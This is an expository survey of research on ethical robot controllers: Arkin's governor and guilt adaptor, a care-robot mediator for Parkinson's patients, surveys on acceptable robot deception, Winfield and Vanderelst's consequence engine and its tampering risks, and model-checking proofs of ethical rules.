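The adaptor changes the robot's later behaviour without retraining the controller, so the robot may keep proposing soup and having the proposal refused. The guilt mechanism also doesn't correct the prediction that went wrong. A robot that underestimates how easily a bowl tips over will still underestimate it next time, although it will be serving a less dangerous drink.

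In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin reports only simulation results for the guilt mechanism. He hopes to extend it to compassion, sympathy and remorse in robots that care for children and old people.

### A robot between patient and caregiver

Parkinson's disease often weakens control of the facial muscles, a symptom called facial masking. In *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen cite evidence that people, including health professionals, tend to judge someone with a still face as cold, apathetic or incompetent, regardless of what that person feels. Patients can describe their feelings accurately, but listeners often discount what an expressionless person says. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Tufts University, planned a robot that would sit with the patient and caregiver and help prevent these misunderstandings.

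The care robot reuses both military components, the adaptor and the governor. The adaptor's guilt formula became an empathy formula with the same terms. Jaeeun Shim led the work on the new governor. According to *Intervening Ethical Governor*, a page on Shim's website, the adaptor looks for moments when the patient feels shame and the caregiver responds with too little empathy. The robot then reacts with body language. The governor handles more extreme situations, in which someone has broken a rule, and makes the robot speak as well as gesture.

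In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin (2015) replaced the military constraints with if-then rules because the robot needed several possible responses, while the military system only had to permit or forbid firing. They drew six rules from clinical manuals.

| Rule | Trigger | One thing the robot may say |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | Patient's voice stays well above its average from the first minutes | "Let's calm down now." |
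| No foul language | Foul words exceed a set number | As above |
| No interrupting | Patient talks over the caregiver, except with "uh-huh" and the like | As above |
| No withdrawal | Patient is quiet for longer than a set time | "Could you please answer those questions?" |
| Stay in the session | Seat sensor detects nobody for a set time | "Could you come back and continue the session?" |
| Safety first | Situation matches a risk coded from the patient's records | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

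When several rules apply, the governor ranks them by priorities an expert has set, with safety at the top, and picks at random between rules of equal rank. The robot says one thing at a time, taken from the highest-ranked rule, and may add gestures from the other rules if those gestures don't need the same motors. If a response fails to end a violation, the robot stops using that response. A user can therefore predict fairly well when the robot will step in, but not which stock phrase it will use.

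The military governor checks what the robot proposes to do, while the care robot's governor checks what the people are doing and interrupts their conversation only when it detects a problem. There is no second check on whether the robot's own remark will do harm, for example by shaming a patient in front of his wife.

Some of the rules look doubtful. The main source for the three rules on anger is a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse. The rule against withdrawal relies on the volume of the patient's voice, but Parkinson's disease often makes speech soft, so the rule could wrongly detect withdrawal in many of the people it is meant to help. Although the project began with caregivers who misread patients, five of the six rules concern only the patient's conduct, so a caregiver can shout and interrupt without breaking any of them. The sixth covers risks to either person.

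Shim and Arkin had one specialist in occupational therapy for Parkinson's disease review a draft. The specialist asked for safety to take priority, for more use of the patient's medical history, and for phrases that did not blame patients. Shim and Arkin revised the rules and responses accordingly.

### What older viewers thought of it

Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati then put the governor on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and published the evaluation in 2017. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) describes the evaluation. Actors played four scenes in which the robot intervened: an angry outburst, a withdrawn patient, an attempt to leave the session and a safety risk. Nine elderly people watched videos of the scenes and answered open-ended questions in a standardised interview.

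They thought the safety intervention was the most appropriate and essential. They disliked the other three, in which the robot seemed judgmental, commanding and critical of the patient. They thought it would be better for the robot to alert the caregiver discreetly and let the caregiver deal with the problem.

Nine people watching actors can't establish how patients would react over weeks of real care. The 2015 plan was for focus groups of patients and caregivers, but Shim's page describes the interviewees as people aged 60 or over, who may not have had Parkinson's disease. The study was also about whether the interventions seemed acceptable, so it has little bearing on how often the robot would miss an outburst or mistake a lively conversation for one. But the occupational therapy expert had made the same complaint about the draft, and the interviewees still made it after the revision, so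 it is harder to dismiss as a quirk of nine viewers.

People don't always mind criticism from a robot. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz also describe a study by Tahir and colleagues in which a Nao gave two speakers feedback such as "Please lower your volume." Participants liked receiving it, though some felt interrupted. But the experimenters had asked them to talk too loudly or interrupt, so the robot wasn't criticizing their real manners.

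*A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) later proposed a model that identifies problems in the patient-caregiver relationship before it selects an intervention. This is closer to the project's original goal.

### Pills, Connect Four and the choice of moral theory

Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) went further in a later project, a three-year plan for robots that could switch between ethical frameworks, described in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*. When the frameworks gave conflicting verdicts, the robot's moral emotions would determine which one applied. For instance, a utilitarian discriminator might approve a white lie that a Kantian one would reject.

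*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of lay people and ethics experts about whether deception is acceptable in two scenarios. In one, an older adult learning to sort pills makes mistakes and gets frustrated, and a deception might keep them at the task. In the other, a child is playing Connect Four, and the other player could let the child win by playing badly or ignoring cheating. The researchers treated pill sorting as high-risk, because errors can be fatal, and the game as low-risk.

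The 100 valid lay responses were collected through Amazon's Mechanical Turk in January 2020. The following month, 22 of the 30 invited experts replied. Lay people gave their own opinion, yes or no, while the experts answered according to each of five frameworks (utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics) and could also say "uncertain". The experts chose "uncertain" in 22% of answers about pills and 38% of answers about the game, and the analysis excludes those answers.

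Each respondent judged both scenarios, so Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the people who accepted deception in one scenario but rejected it in the other. These are the resulting p-values, where a low value suggests a real difference between the scenarios:

| View | One mistake each | Half the pills wrong; five games lost in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Lay opinion | 0.055 | below 0.0001 |
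| Utilitarianism | 0.219 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.008 |

When both people were doing badly, judgments about deceiving the older adult were significantly stricter than those about deceiving the child, both among lay respondents and under four of the five frameworks. After a single mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care.

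The expert figures are based on very few people. In the exact version of McNemar's test, which Chen and colleagues used for small samples, six respondents who all differ in the same direction give p = 2 × (½)⁶ = 0.031, the value for the ethics of care after one mistake. Five give 0.063, the value for Kantian ethics, so the contrast between the two theories is probably due to a single expert. Because the table contains twelve tests, a Bonferroni correction for multiple testing would also lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. Lay opinion, utilitarianism and the ethics of care would still be significant in the more serious case, which is reasonable evidence that people distinguish between the two scenarios.

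It is less clear why they do. The scenarios differ in risk, but one also involves an old person and medicine, and the other a child and a game. In *From HHI to HRI*, Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2023) describe a second lay survey designed to separate these factors. It replaces the child at the board game with an adult and adds a scenario about teaching a young child to swim.

The published tests compare the two scenarios within each framework, so they don't show how often the frameworks disagree about the same act, which matters more for a robot that switches between them. Switching would accomplish little if the frameworks nearly always agreed. If they often disagreed, a user would have to know the robot's emotional state to predict whether it would deceive her, and the readable rules of the original governor would lose much of their value.

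In 2022, Chen and colleagues published a design for the architecture, which uses stored cases to help choose between frameworks. Borenstein and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had so far looked at the issue and the data only through interactions between humans, and that it was "largely an open question" whether the results carry over to robots. Neither the 2022 survey paper nor the 2023 follow-up reports a test of the full architecture on a robot.

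### Should a robot reason morally at all?

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, doubt that anyone should build robots with moral reasoning. Researchers often argue that robots will work in places like hospitals, where they could harm people, and so must be able to tell right from wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this confuses working in a morally sensitive place with having a moral role. They argue that a robot must be safe to prevent harm, but doesn't have to be a moral agent. They also doubt that moral reasoning would earn public trust, prevent misuse of robots or surpass human judgement, and they want commercial development of such robots to stop until supporters offer better reasons for it.

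The objection barely affects the governor's prohibitions. A rule such as "serving a drink AND fasting order active" is an interlock, like the switch that stops a microwave oven when the door opens. The person who wrote the rule did the moral thinking beforehand. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept such an interlock and ask only that its makers call it a safety device and test it like one, with a list of hazards and a count of failures. That would be a better test than one simulated funeral.

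The objection is stronger against simulated guilt. A counter labelled "spills" would restrict the care robot just as well as one labelled "guilt", and it wouldn't tempt anyone to think the robot was sorry. The objection is strongest against the step that weighs likely deaths against the success of a mission, and against a robot that selects its own moral theory, because in those cases the designers have left a moral judgment to the machine.

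Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan (2021) reply in *Making moral machines* that there are strong reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly, and that the debate should be about which kinds of moral machine suit which settings and purposes. They argue partly that safety is only one moral concern. A robot among people can also affect their privacy, dignity and freedom to decide for themselves, and these sometimes conflict with safety.

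This matters for the obligations and for the Parkinson's rules that don't concern physical danger. Whether a patient may walk out of a therapy session is a question about his autonomy. Shim and Arkin's governor treats his absence as a violation, and checking it against safety standards would not have revealed the mistake.

The interviews partly support both sides. Viewers welcomed the robot when it enforced safety and resented it when it enforced manners, much as van Wynsberghe and Robbins might have predicted. But the viewers also suggested that the robot speak discreetly to the caregiver, and to do that it would still have to recognise when someone is being humiliated and judge what would make the humiliation worse.

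When the resident with low blood sugar is under a fasting order and a nurse is nearby, the robot can withhold the juice and call the nurse, who then makes the moral decision. Ordinary safety engineering can establish how reliably the robot calls for help. If no nurse can come in time, the robot has to break one of the two rules, and the original governor always obeys the prohibition and withholds the juice.

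## Winfield and Vanderelst's ethical layer: simulate, score, override

Arkin's governor treats doing nothing as permissible, even when someone will come to harm as a result. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, built a robot that also considers the consequences of inaction. It simulates several possible actions, including standing still, scores the predicted outcome of each for itself and for a person nearby, and applies a rule to the scores. It can therefore step in to prevent harm as well as refrain from causing it.

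Winfield (2025) recalls in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that until 2014 he thought a moral machine was impossible. He changed his mind after thinking about someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement without looking. A bystander who steps in has to care what happens, but also predict where the person's next steps will lead. Roboticists already had software for this kind of prediction in the simulators they routinely use to test code before running it on a robot. Winfield's group gave a robot a simulator to use while it worked.

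### The consequence engine

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) use an ordinary robot controller as the generator. It steers the robot towards its goal and around obstacles, and could run the robot alone. The discriminator is a *consequence engine* that runs in parallel with the controller. Starting from the current positions of the robot and the people around it, the engine simulates the robot's possible actions one at a time. It scores the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), separately for the robot and for each person. A rule then turns these scores into weights that favour or suppress actions in the controller.

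The engine is a chooser, but it repeats the comparison every half second while the robot moves, so it also works as an interrupter.

In the published example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |
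| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |

If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the rule selects an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action with the lowest danger score for the human. Here the human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot takes the action that scores 4 and moves ahead and to the right, into the human's path, although two other actions would put it in no danger. With no human present, it would turn left or stand still.

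Winfield and colleagues note that this closely matches Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. They do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. A philosopher quoted in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* suggests claiming only that the robot takes one kind of moral consideration into account, not that it necessarily chooses the right action all things considered.

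The rule also counts actions as "equally safe" for the human when none of them can save her. If she is so close to the hole that the robot can't reach her in time, all four of her scores are 10, and the robot looks after itself. That is reasonable when the robot can intervene only with its body. A care robot could shout a warning if shouting were on its list of actions.

The choice also depends heavily on the score of 4 for a collision, which Winfield and colleagues describe as unsafe but probably low-risk. That score may be right for a small, slow robot and a healthy adult, but a collision could cause a frail woman of 85 to fall. If the designers scored it at 10, her four scores would be equal, and the robot would let her walk into the hole.

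In his 2025 talk, Winfield describes "ahead right" as the action with the lowest combined score, 8 compared with 10, 10 and 20 for the others. Adding the scores gives the same answer as the rule here, but the two methods can give different answers. An action that scored 5 for the human and 0 for the robot would have the lowest sum, but a robot following the rule would still choose the collision, which scores 4 for the human. A robot that minimised the sum would sometimes accept more danger to a person to reduce the danger to itself.

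### Three trials with wheeled robots

Winfield and colleagues tested the consequence engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in a 220 by 180 cm arena with a virtual hole measuring 60 by 60 cm. One e-puck, called A after Asimov, had the engine. Another, called H, was a *proxy human*, meaning it stood in for a person. H had no information about the hole and drove straight ahead unless its infrared sensors detected an obstacle.

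The simulator needed more computing power than an e-puck had, so it ran on a laptop. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, which allowed about 300 seconds of simulation in each half-second cycle. That was enough to simulate ten seconds of each of about 30 actions, each a drive to one point on a grid around the hole and the goal. Because there were so many actions, the researchers replaced the hand-written table with a formula. One term drew A towards its goal. A stronger term drew A towards anyone in danger and was zero when no one was. The engine also penalised any action that led A into the hole.

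In the first trial, A was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, H headed for the hole, and A left its route to intercept it. H's obstacle avoidance turned it away, and A then continued to its goal. Winfield and colleagues report that this worked in every run, but they do not say how many runs there were.

The third trial added a second proxy human, H2, as far from the hole as H. Winfield's blog post about the work, *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (2014), gives results for 33 runs. Robot A rescued one proxy human in 16 runs, both in three, and neither in the other 14 (42%). The paper gives matching percentages, with at least one rescue in about 58% of runs and two in 9%.

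According to Winfield, robot A clearly had time to rescue one of the two proxy humans. In the videos, it started towards one, turned almost immediately towards the other, and lost the time it needed to rescue either, which he calls dithering. The engine starts afresh every half second and keeps no record of its previous choice. When two proxy humans are in nearly equal danger, a small change in position can reverse their ranking, and the robot turns round.

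Each of those choices followed the rule, and the engine had detected both dangers. An engineer who checked the decisions one by one would have found no missed violation, because the mistake lay in their sequence. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successful runs to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and A dealt with it before the other mattered.

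### Four experiments with humanoids

Winfield then worked with Dieter Vanderelst, a colleague in Bristol, on a more general version for humanoid robots. They called it an ethical layer because it sits on top of an existing controller and evaluates the controller's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes tests with two Nao robots in a 3 by 2.5 m arena. The blue robot had the ethical layer, and the red one stood in for a human. Two small tables marked locations A and B, and the researchers designated one of these locations as dangerous.

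About once a second, the blue robot inferred the red one's destination from the direction of its gaze. It then considered up to five places to go, namely the two tables and three points along the red robot's predicted path, and dropped any it couldn't reach in time. For each remaining place it simulated where both robots would end up, and converted the distance from the danger, d (in metres), into a safety score:

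S = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))).

The score is 0.5 at 25 cm from the danger and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the human's score is above 0.75 (about 36 cm), the layer rates the action by the robot's own safety and by whether it obeys any order the human has given. At or below 0.75, only the human's safety counts. The layer overrides the controller when the best action beats the next best by at least 0.2, a margin meant to stop the robot from switching over trivial differences.

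Vanderelst and Winfield used Asimov's three laws as test rules: a robot must protect humans, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority. They accepted that other researchers consider the laws unsuitable for real robots and used them only for the demonstration.

| Experiment | Situation | What the blue robot did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Its default goal is dangerous; the human stands still and gives no order | Went to the safe table instead |
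| 2. Obedience | The human orders it to the dangerous table | Went there |
| 3. Human safety | The human walks towards the dangerous table | Intercepted the human, then went on to its own goal |
| 4. Safety against obedience | As in 3, but the human has ordered it to the other table | Intercepted the human first, then obeyed |

The code was the same in every experiment, and only the goals and the dangerous location changed. In the third experiment, the blue robot came closer to the danger than the red one did because it had to get in front. The experiments are good demonstrations that the priorities work together in one program, but the five plotted trials of each are weak evidence of reliability. Five successes in five trials are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 45%.

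An earlier version, *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), lists reasons for keeping the layer separate from the controller. Engineers can examine the layer by itself, for instance with model checking, a method for proving properties of software. The layer can also store the data behind each decision and use them to justify the robot's behaviour. Vanderelst and Winfield also argue that simulation removes the need to list every hazard in advance, because the robot models hazards as it meets them. The experiments did not test this claim, because the researchers told the robot which table was dangerous.

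### What commitment would gain and cost

The humanoid robots also dithered. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) describes five trials in which two proxy humans walked towards danger while a Nao with the ethical layer stood midway between the danger zones. In three trials the Nao set off towards one and then switched to the other. Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive". He says it ran the same code as in the trials with one human, which suggests that the margin of 0.2 was in place and did not prevent the switching. This may be partly because the safety formula is steep. If a proxy human's predicted stopping point moves from 20 cm to 30 cm from the danger, the score rises from 0.38 to 0.62, a rise larger than the margin.

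An obvious remedy is to make the robot remember its first choice and stick to it. In *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, slides from 2015, Winfield, Blum and Liu reject this as "just as bad" because it replaces indecision with "uni-decision". That judgment seems too harsh for the arena with the hole. Over the 33 runs, A saved 22 of the 66 proxy humans. If it had stayed with its first choice until that one was safe, it would have saved at least 33, assuming it could always reach that one in time. It could still have gone on to the second when time allowed, as it did in three runs. People nearby would also have found it easier to predict whom the robot would help.

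Committing to a decision becomes a problem when circumstances change. Suppose a care robot sets off to stop a resident who is walking towards a wet floor. She pauses to read a noticeboard, and meanwhile a man across the room starts to get out of a wheelchair with its brakes off. A robot bound to its first decision would keep guarding the woman, who is no longer in danger. A better rule would release the robot once the first person is safe or out of reach, or when another danger is much worse. The designers would have to decide how much worse, and if they set a low threshold, the robot would start dithering again.

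Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists should determine it. This is a good reason not to let engineers decide, for example, that a robot should save the younger person. It is a weaker reason not to make the robot stick with a choice once made, since doing so favours nobody and the choice itself could be random. Even without a rule, the Nao tended to favour the slower of the two proxy humans as a side effect of its scoring, a preference that nobody had chosen on ethical grounds.

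### One line of code

To help someone, a robot with an ethical layer has to predict what will harm her. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) investigate how easily somebody could turn the same predictions against her. They imagine a shell game where a swindler hides a ball under a cup and the player bets on where it is. The player has a robot assistant with X-ray vision that can point out the right cup.

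In their laboratory version, two places on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. The blue Nao had information about which was correct, but the red Nao, which stood in for a human, did not. When the red Nao headed for one of the buttons, the blue Nao had five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. The ethical layer simulated each option and gave each robot a score that rose with its predicted distance from the incorrect button.

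The preprint of the paper, posted by Vanderelst and Winfield in 2016, gives the line of code that determined how the blue robot used these scores. If h is the human's score, r the robot's own and q the value the robot maximises, the three versions were:

| Version | Value maximised | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q = h | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the correct button, and the human switches |
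| Competitive | q = r | Robot goes to the correct button and blocks the human | Robot goes to the correct button, and the human loses |
| Aggressive | q = −h | Robot points to the incorrect button, and the human switches | Robot does nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield ran each of the six cases three times. The runs show that a program able to predict what helps someone can also find what harms her if the sign of its score is reversed, a result Vanderelst and Winfield call "hardly surprising". The red robot always followed the pointing arm because they had programmed it to, so the runs don't show whether the trick would fool a person.

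Vanderelst and Winfield argue that an ethical robot is much easier to turn into a weapon than a robot without explicit ethics, because a few rules control its behaviour. This is their reply to the objection that any machine becomes dangerous if someone rewrites its goal, and it is more convincing for a chooser than for a gate. If an attacker reverses the score in a chooser, the robot searches its list of actions for the most harmful one. Disabling the gate on the painkillers is also dangerous, but the robot then only fetches whatever the residents ask for.

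They discuss three ways in which a robot's ethics could go wrong, with safeguards for each:

- A manufacturer might build in subtly unethical behaviour to exploit vulnerable customers. Vanderelst and Winfield know of no technical defence, but they think damage to the company's reputation would be a deterrent and that standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, would help.
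- A user or technician might choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. The best protection is to have no adjustable ethics settings at all.
- A hacker might change the rules, perhaps across a whole fleet of driverless cars. Designers could encrypt the rules or make the robot verify them with a secure server, though neither would stop a determined attacker who stole the keys.

The second safeguard reverses some of Vanderelst and Winfield's earlier advice. In 2016 they had listed adaptability among the advantages of a separate layer, partly because different users might want different ethical settings. In a nursing home, one resident may welcome a robot that steps in front of her and another may hate it. Hard-coded rules would protect both residents from a malicious technician but suit only one.

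They also changed their minds about what should happen when the server cannot verify the rules. In the 2016 preprint, the failure disables the robot, so anyone who can cut the network connection can stop every robot in the building. In the 2018 paper, it disables only the ethical rules, so the same attack leaves the robots running without their ethical override. For a care robot, it would be safer to keep a few fixed limits on speed and force in separate hardware that works without a server, although those limits wouldn't prevent a reprogrammed robot from lying.

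The two versions also reach different conclusions. In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield advocated ethical robots, provided that law and regulation prevented their misuse. By 2018 they thought the risk of tampering raised "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots, even with strong governance. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield explained that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but he was no longer sure.

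The experiment supports their worry about tampering but doesn't settle whether to build such robots, because it didn't measure how likely an attack is or how many injuries the unmodified robot would prevent. Leaving out the ethical layer is also risky, since the robot may then do nothing while someone walks into the hole. Their caution seems right for driverless cars, where one successful attack could affect thousands of vehicles. An attacker would have much less to gain from a slow robot in a single nursing home, with its rules stored locally.

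### From the arena to a home

In his 2025 talk, Winfield said that no ethical robots were in real-world use and that none seemed likely for some years. He still presented the e-puck and Nao trials as his main evidence, and he explained the dithering as he had in 2014. The Nao trials reproduced the dithering on a different kind of robot, but that replication came from his own laboratory.

The arena trials avoided several of the hardest problems a robot would face in a home. An overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and programmers supplied the position of the hazard. In the e-puck trials they also built the world model in advance, so A could not respond to changes in its surroundings. In a home, the robot would have to recognise a wet floor or a loose rug through its own cameras. It would miss some of these hazards, and the consequence engine can't protect anyone from a hazard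 that isn't in its simulation.

The proxy humans were also unusually easy to rescue. The e-puck H turned away whenever another robot came close, and the red Nao stopped if the blue one came within half a metre. A person might step around the robot, push past it or trip over it. The rescuer was also much faster, since the blue Nao could walk at up to 8 cm per second and the red one walked at about 3. The red Nao therefore moved only 3 cm between decisions. An old person walking at 80 cm per second would move 80 cm, more than twice the distance that separated "dangerous" from "safe" in the scoring formula. Faster computers can shorten the interval between decisions, but a robot that moved nearly three times as fast as the residents would itself be a hazard.

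The engine also used a simple model of the human, assuming that H would continue in a straight line at its current speed. Frequent updates corrected the small errors. The assumption can fail when both sides react. In a later experiment by Winfield, described in the 2018 paper, two robots with consequence engines approached each other, and each predicted that the other would go straight on. They passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the fifth, they turned into each other's path at the same moment and had to resolve the impasse. Residents would likewise react to the robot while it was predicting their movements.

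Prediction can also slow a robot down. Winfield tested a robot that had to travel along a corridor past five others that did not use prediction. With the consequence engine, it always kept a safe distance from them and travelled only a little farther, but according to Scientific American the trip took 50 percent longer than going straight through. That delay is acceptable for a robot carrying laundry, but less so for one on its way to somebody who has fallen.

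A home also differs from the arena because the person may know about the danger and accept it. A resident who walks across a wet floor to answer the door may not want a robot in her way. Some of Winfield's experiments began to address this by having the robot call out "danger!" If the proxy human replied "ok, understood", the robot changed its model of that human from irresponsible to responsible and did not intervene. This respects the wishes of a competent adult, but a resident with dementia might give the same answer without understanding the warning.

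## Proving what the rule-based part will do

Trials can show that an ethical layer worked on particular occasions, but they cannot cover every situation. A rule-based discriminator is often a small program that decides from a limited set of facts, so a computer may be able to check every decision the program could make.

In model checking, an engineer supplies a description of the program and a property it should always have, such as "the robot never brings medicine when no dose is due". A *state* is everything the program is keeping track of at one moment. The model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible next step. When it reaches an end, or a state it has already visited, it goes back and tries another branch. If it finds a state that breaks the property, it reports the steps that led there, called a counterexample. If it checks every reachable state without finding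 one, it has proved the property for that description of the program.

### Two rules and three actions

Suppose the nursing-home robot can bring the painkillers, call the nurse or do nothing. The generator proposes one of these actions, and the discriminator can replace it using two rules:

- **Pain rule:** if the proposal is to do nothing and the resident is in severe pain, call the nurse.
- **Medicine rule:** if the proposal is to bring the painkillers and no dose is due, do nothing.

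The discriminator applies the pain rule first and then the medicine rule. With three possible proposals, a dose that is due or not, and severe pain or none, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. The engineer wants to prove that the robot never brings the painkillers early and never does nothing while the resident is in severe pain. The first property holds in all 12 cases, but the second fails in one of the four where the generator proposes the painkillers:

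| Dose due? | Severe pain? | Pain rule first | Medicine rule first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Bring painkillers | Bring painkillers |
| Yes | Yes | Bring painkillers | Bring painkillers |
| No | No | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| No | Yes | **Do nothing** | Call the nurse |

In the last row, the medicine rule changes the proposal to "do nothing" after the pain rule has run. Reversing the order makes both properties hold in all 12 cases. A tester could easily miss this ordering fault because each rule works properly on its own.

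A person can check 12 cases by hand, but each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases, and 30 such facts have more than a billion combinations. This growth is the main practical limit on model checking.

### The consequence engine on a grid

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates the robot's possible actions and scores the danger of each. They rewrote the engine in a small declarative language. The programmer sets the order of priority (humans, then the robot) and gives each bad outcome a severity, and the language's interpreter uses these to determine the choice.

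The engine first gets the predicted outcomes of every action from a simulator. It then filters the actions for one party at a time. For a party h and a set of actions A, it keeps

f(h, A) = {a ∈ A : Sₕ(a) ≤ Sₕ(a′) for every a′ ∈ A},

where Sₕ(a) is the total severity of what would happen to h if the robot did a. The engine filters for the humans first and then, among the remaining actions, for the robot. The robot's own safety therefore only breaks ties. From whatever is left, the ordinary controller picks the action that brings the robot closest to its goal.

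The language runs in the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a Java toolkit for programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs and goals. A model checker called AJPF can explore every execution of such a program. Because a real arena has infinitely many positions, Dennis and colleagues replaced it with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

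AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. Dennis and colleagues then proved the weaker claim that if the robot believed a human was in danger and believed it had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall.

The researchers had not expected the property to hold for both humans, since the robot might have had to choose between them. The proof was correct, but the property held partly because the robot always began by moving to a far corner. From there, whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked its path to the second, so it couldn't help that human. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculated a 71.875% chance that the second human would fall in and no chance that the first would.

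Dennis and colleagues also did a more general proof without the grid. They gave the engine four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible predictions for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four together. AJPF checked all of them and proved that the engine selects an action that puts the human in the hole only if every other action would too. It also proved that the engine sends the robot into the hole only if each alternative would do the same or would harm the human. These results are more useful than those from the grid because they don't depend on where the human and robot are.

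The proofs also cover some priorities that a designer might not want. Under this ordering, a robot must accept its own destruction if the alternative is to move slightly too close to someone. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can choose a harmless step that leaves it with only harmful ones. AJPF checked a Java reconstruction of the program, while the e-pucks had run on Python code with a weighted formula.

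### Separating the rules from the predictions

In *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues brought the program they checked closer to the one the robot ran. Their ethical layer has four modules. One simulates each task and measures, for example, how near the human would come to danger. If every task leaves the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human. A decision module then applies the rules, and a logging module, the "ethical black box", records the beliefs and comparisons behind each choice.

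Vanderelst and Winfield's earlier layer combined its measurements into a single score. The new decision module compares tasks on one measure at a time: first the human's distance from danger, then the robot's distance from any place the human has ordered it to go, and then the robot's own distance from danger. Each measure has a threshold, and two tasks that both meet it count as equal. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, tasks that leave the human 2 and 3 metres from danger are tied, so the module compares them on the next measure. A task that leaves her 1.2 metres from danger ranks below both.

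This makes a proof feasible. There are infinitely many possible distances, but for each pair of tasks AJPF needs to consider only three results on each measure: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. The programmer writes the rules with a Python library, and a translator automatically turns them into a model that AJPF can check.

Bremner and colleagues ran five experiments with two Nao robots, one of which stood in for a human, and reported one representative trial of each. The first four repeated Vanderelst and Winfield's tests of self-preservation, obedience and rescue, with the same results. The fifth added a low-priority rule that favours interception points where the robot would wait longer. The robot then met the proxy human on its path, whereas in the earlier rescues it had approached from the side because the simulated walking times were inaccurate. The researchers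 had also lowered the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, so the rule was not the only change.

They then checked three properties based on Asimov's laws. The module should never select a task that leaves the human in more danger than an alternative would, unless both tasks are safe enough. It should disobey only to protect the human. It should choose a task that is more dangerous to itself only when human safety or obedience requires it.

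| Tasks compared | Assumptions about the comparisons | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1,192 | 43–52 seconds |
| Three | None | Search unfinished | Stopped after a week |
| Three | No contradictions | 1,708,076 | 64–76 hours |

All three properties held in every search that finished. Even with the extra assumptions, adding a third task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400.

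Those assumptions exclude loops in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1. A loop has no best task, so the module selects nothing. AJPF quickly found this counterexample when the researchers checked whether the module always selects a task. Real distances can't form such a loop, and Bremner and colleagues prove this informally in a supplement, using basic assumptions about space. They also suggest running a monitor on the robot to detect any breach of the assumptions.

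The researchers argue that checking three tasks is enough because the planner adds three, but in the rescue trials the module compared five tasks, including the two original destinations. This difference probably does no harm. The module selects a task only if it beats every other task in a direct comparison, so a short proof by hand would extend the properties to any number of tasks. But that proof would cover only the rules as written, and the model checker was meant to find mistakes in the program.

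### Right reasons and wrong facts

Both studies prove that, given certain beliefs and predictions, the robot makes the choice its rules require. Bremner and colleagues say they can't show that a robot always does the right thing, only that "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

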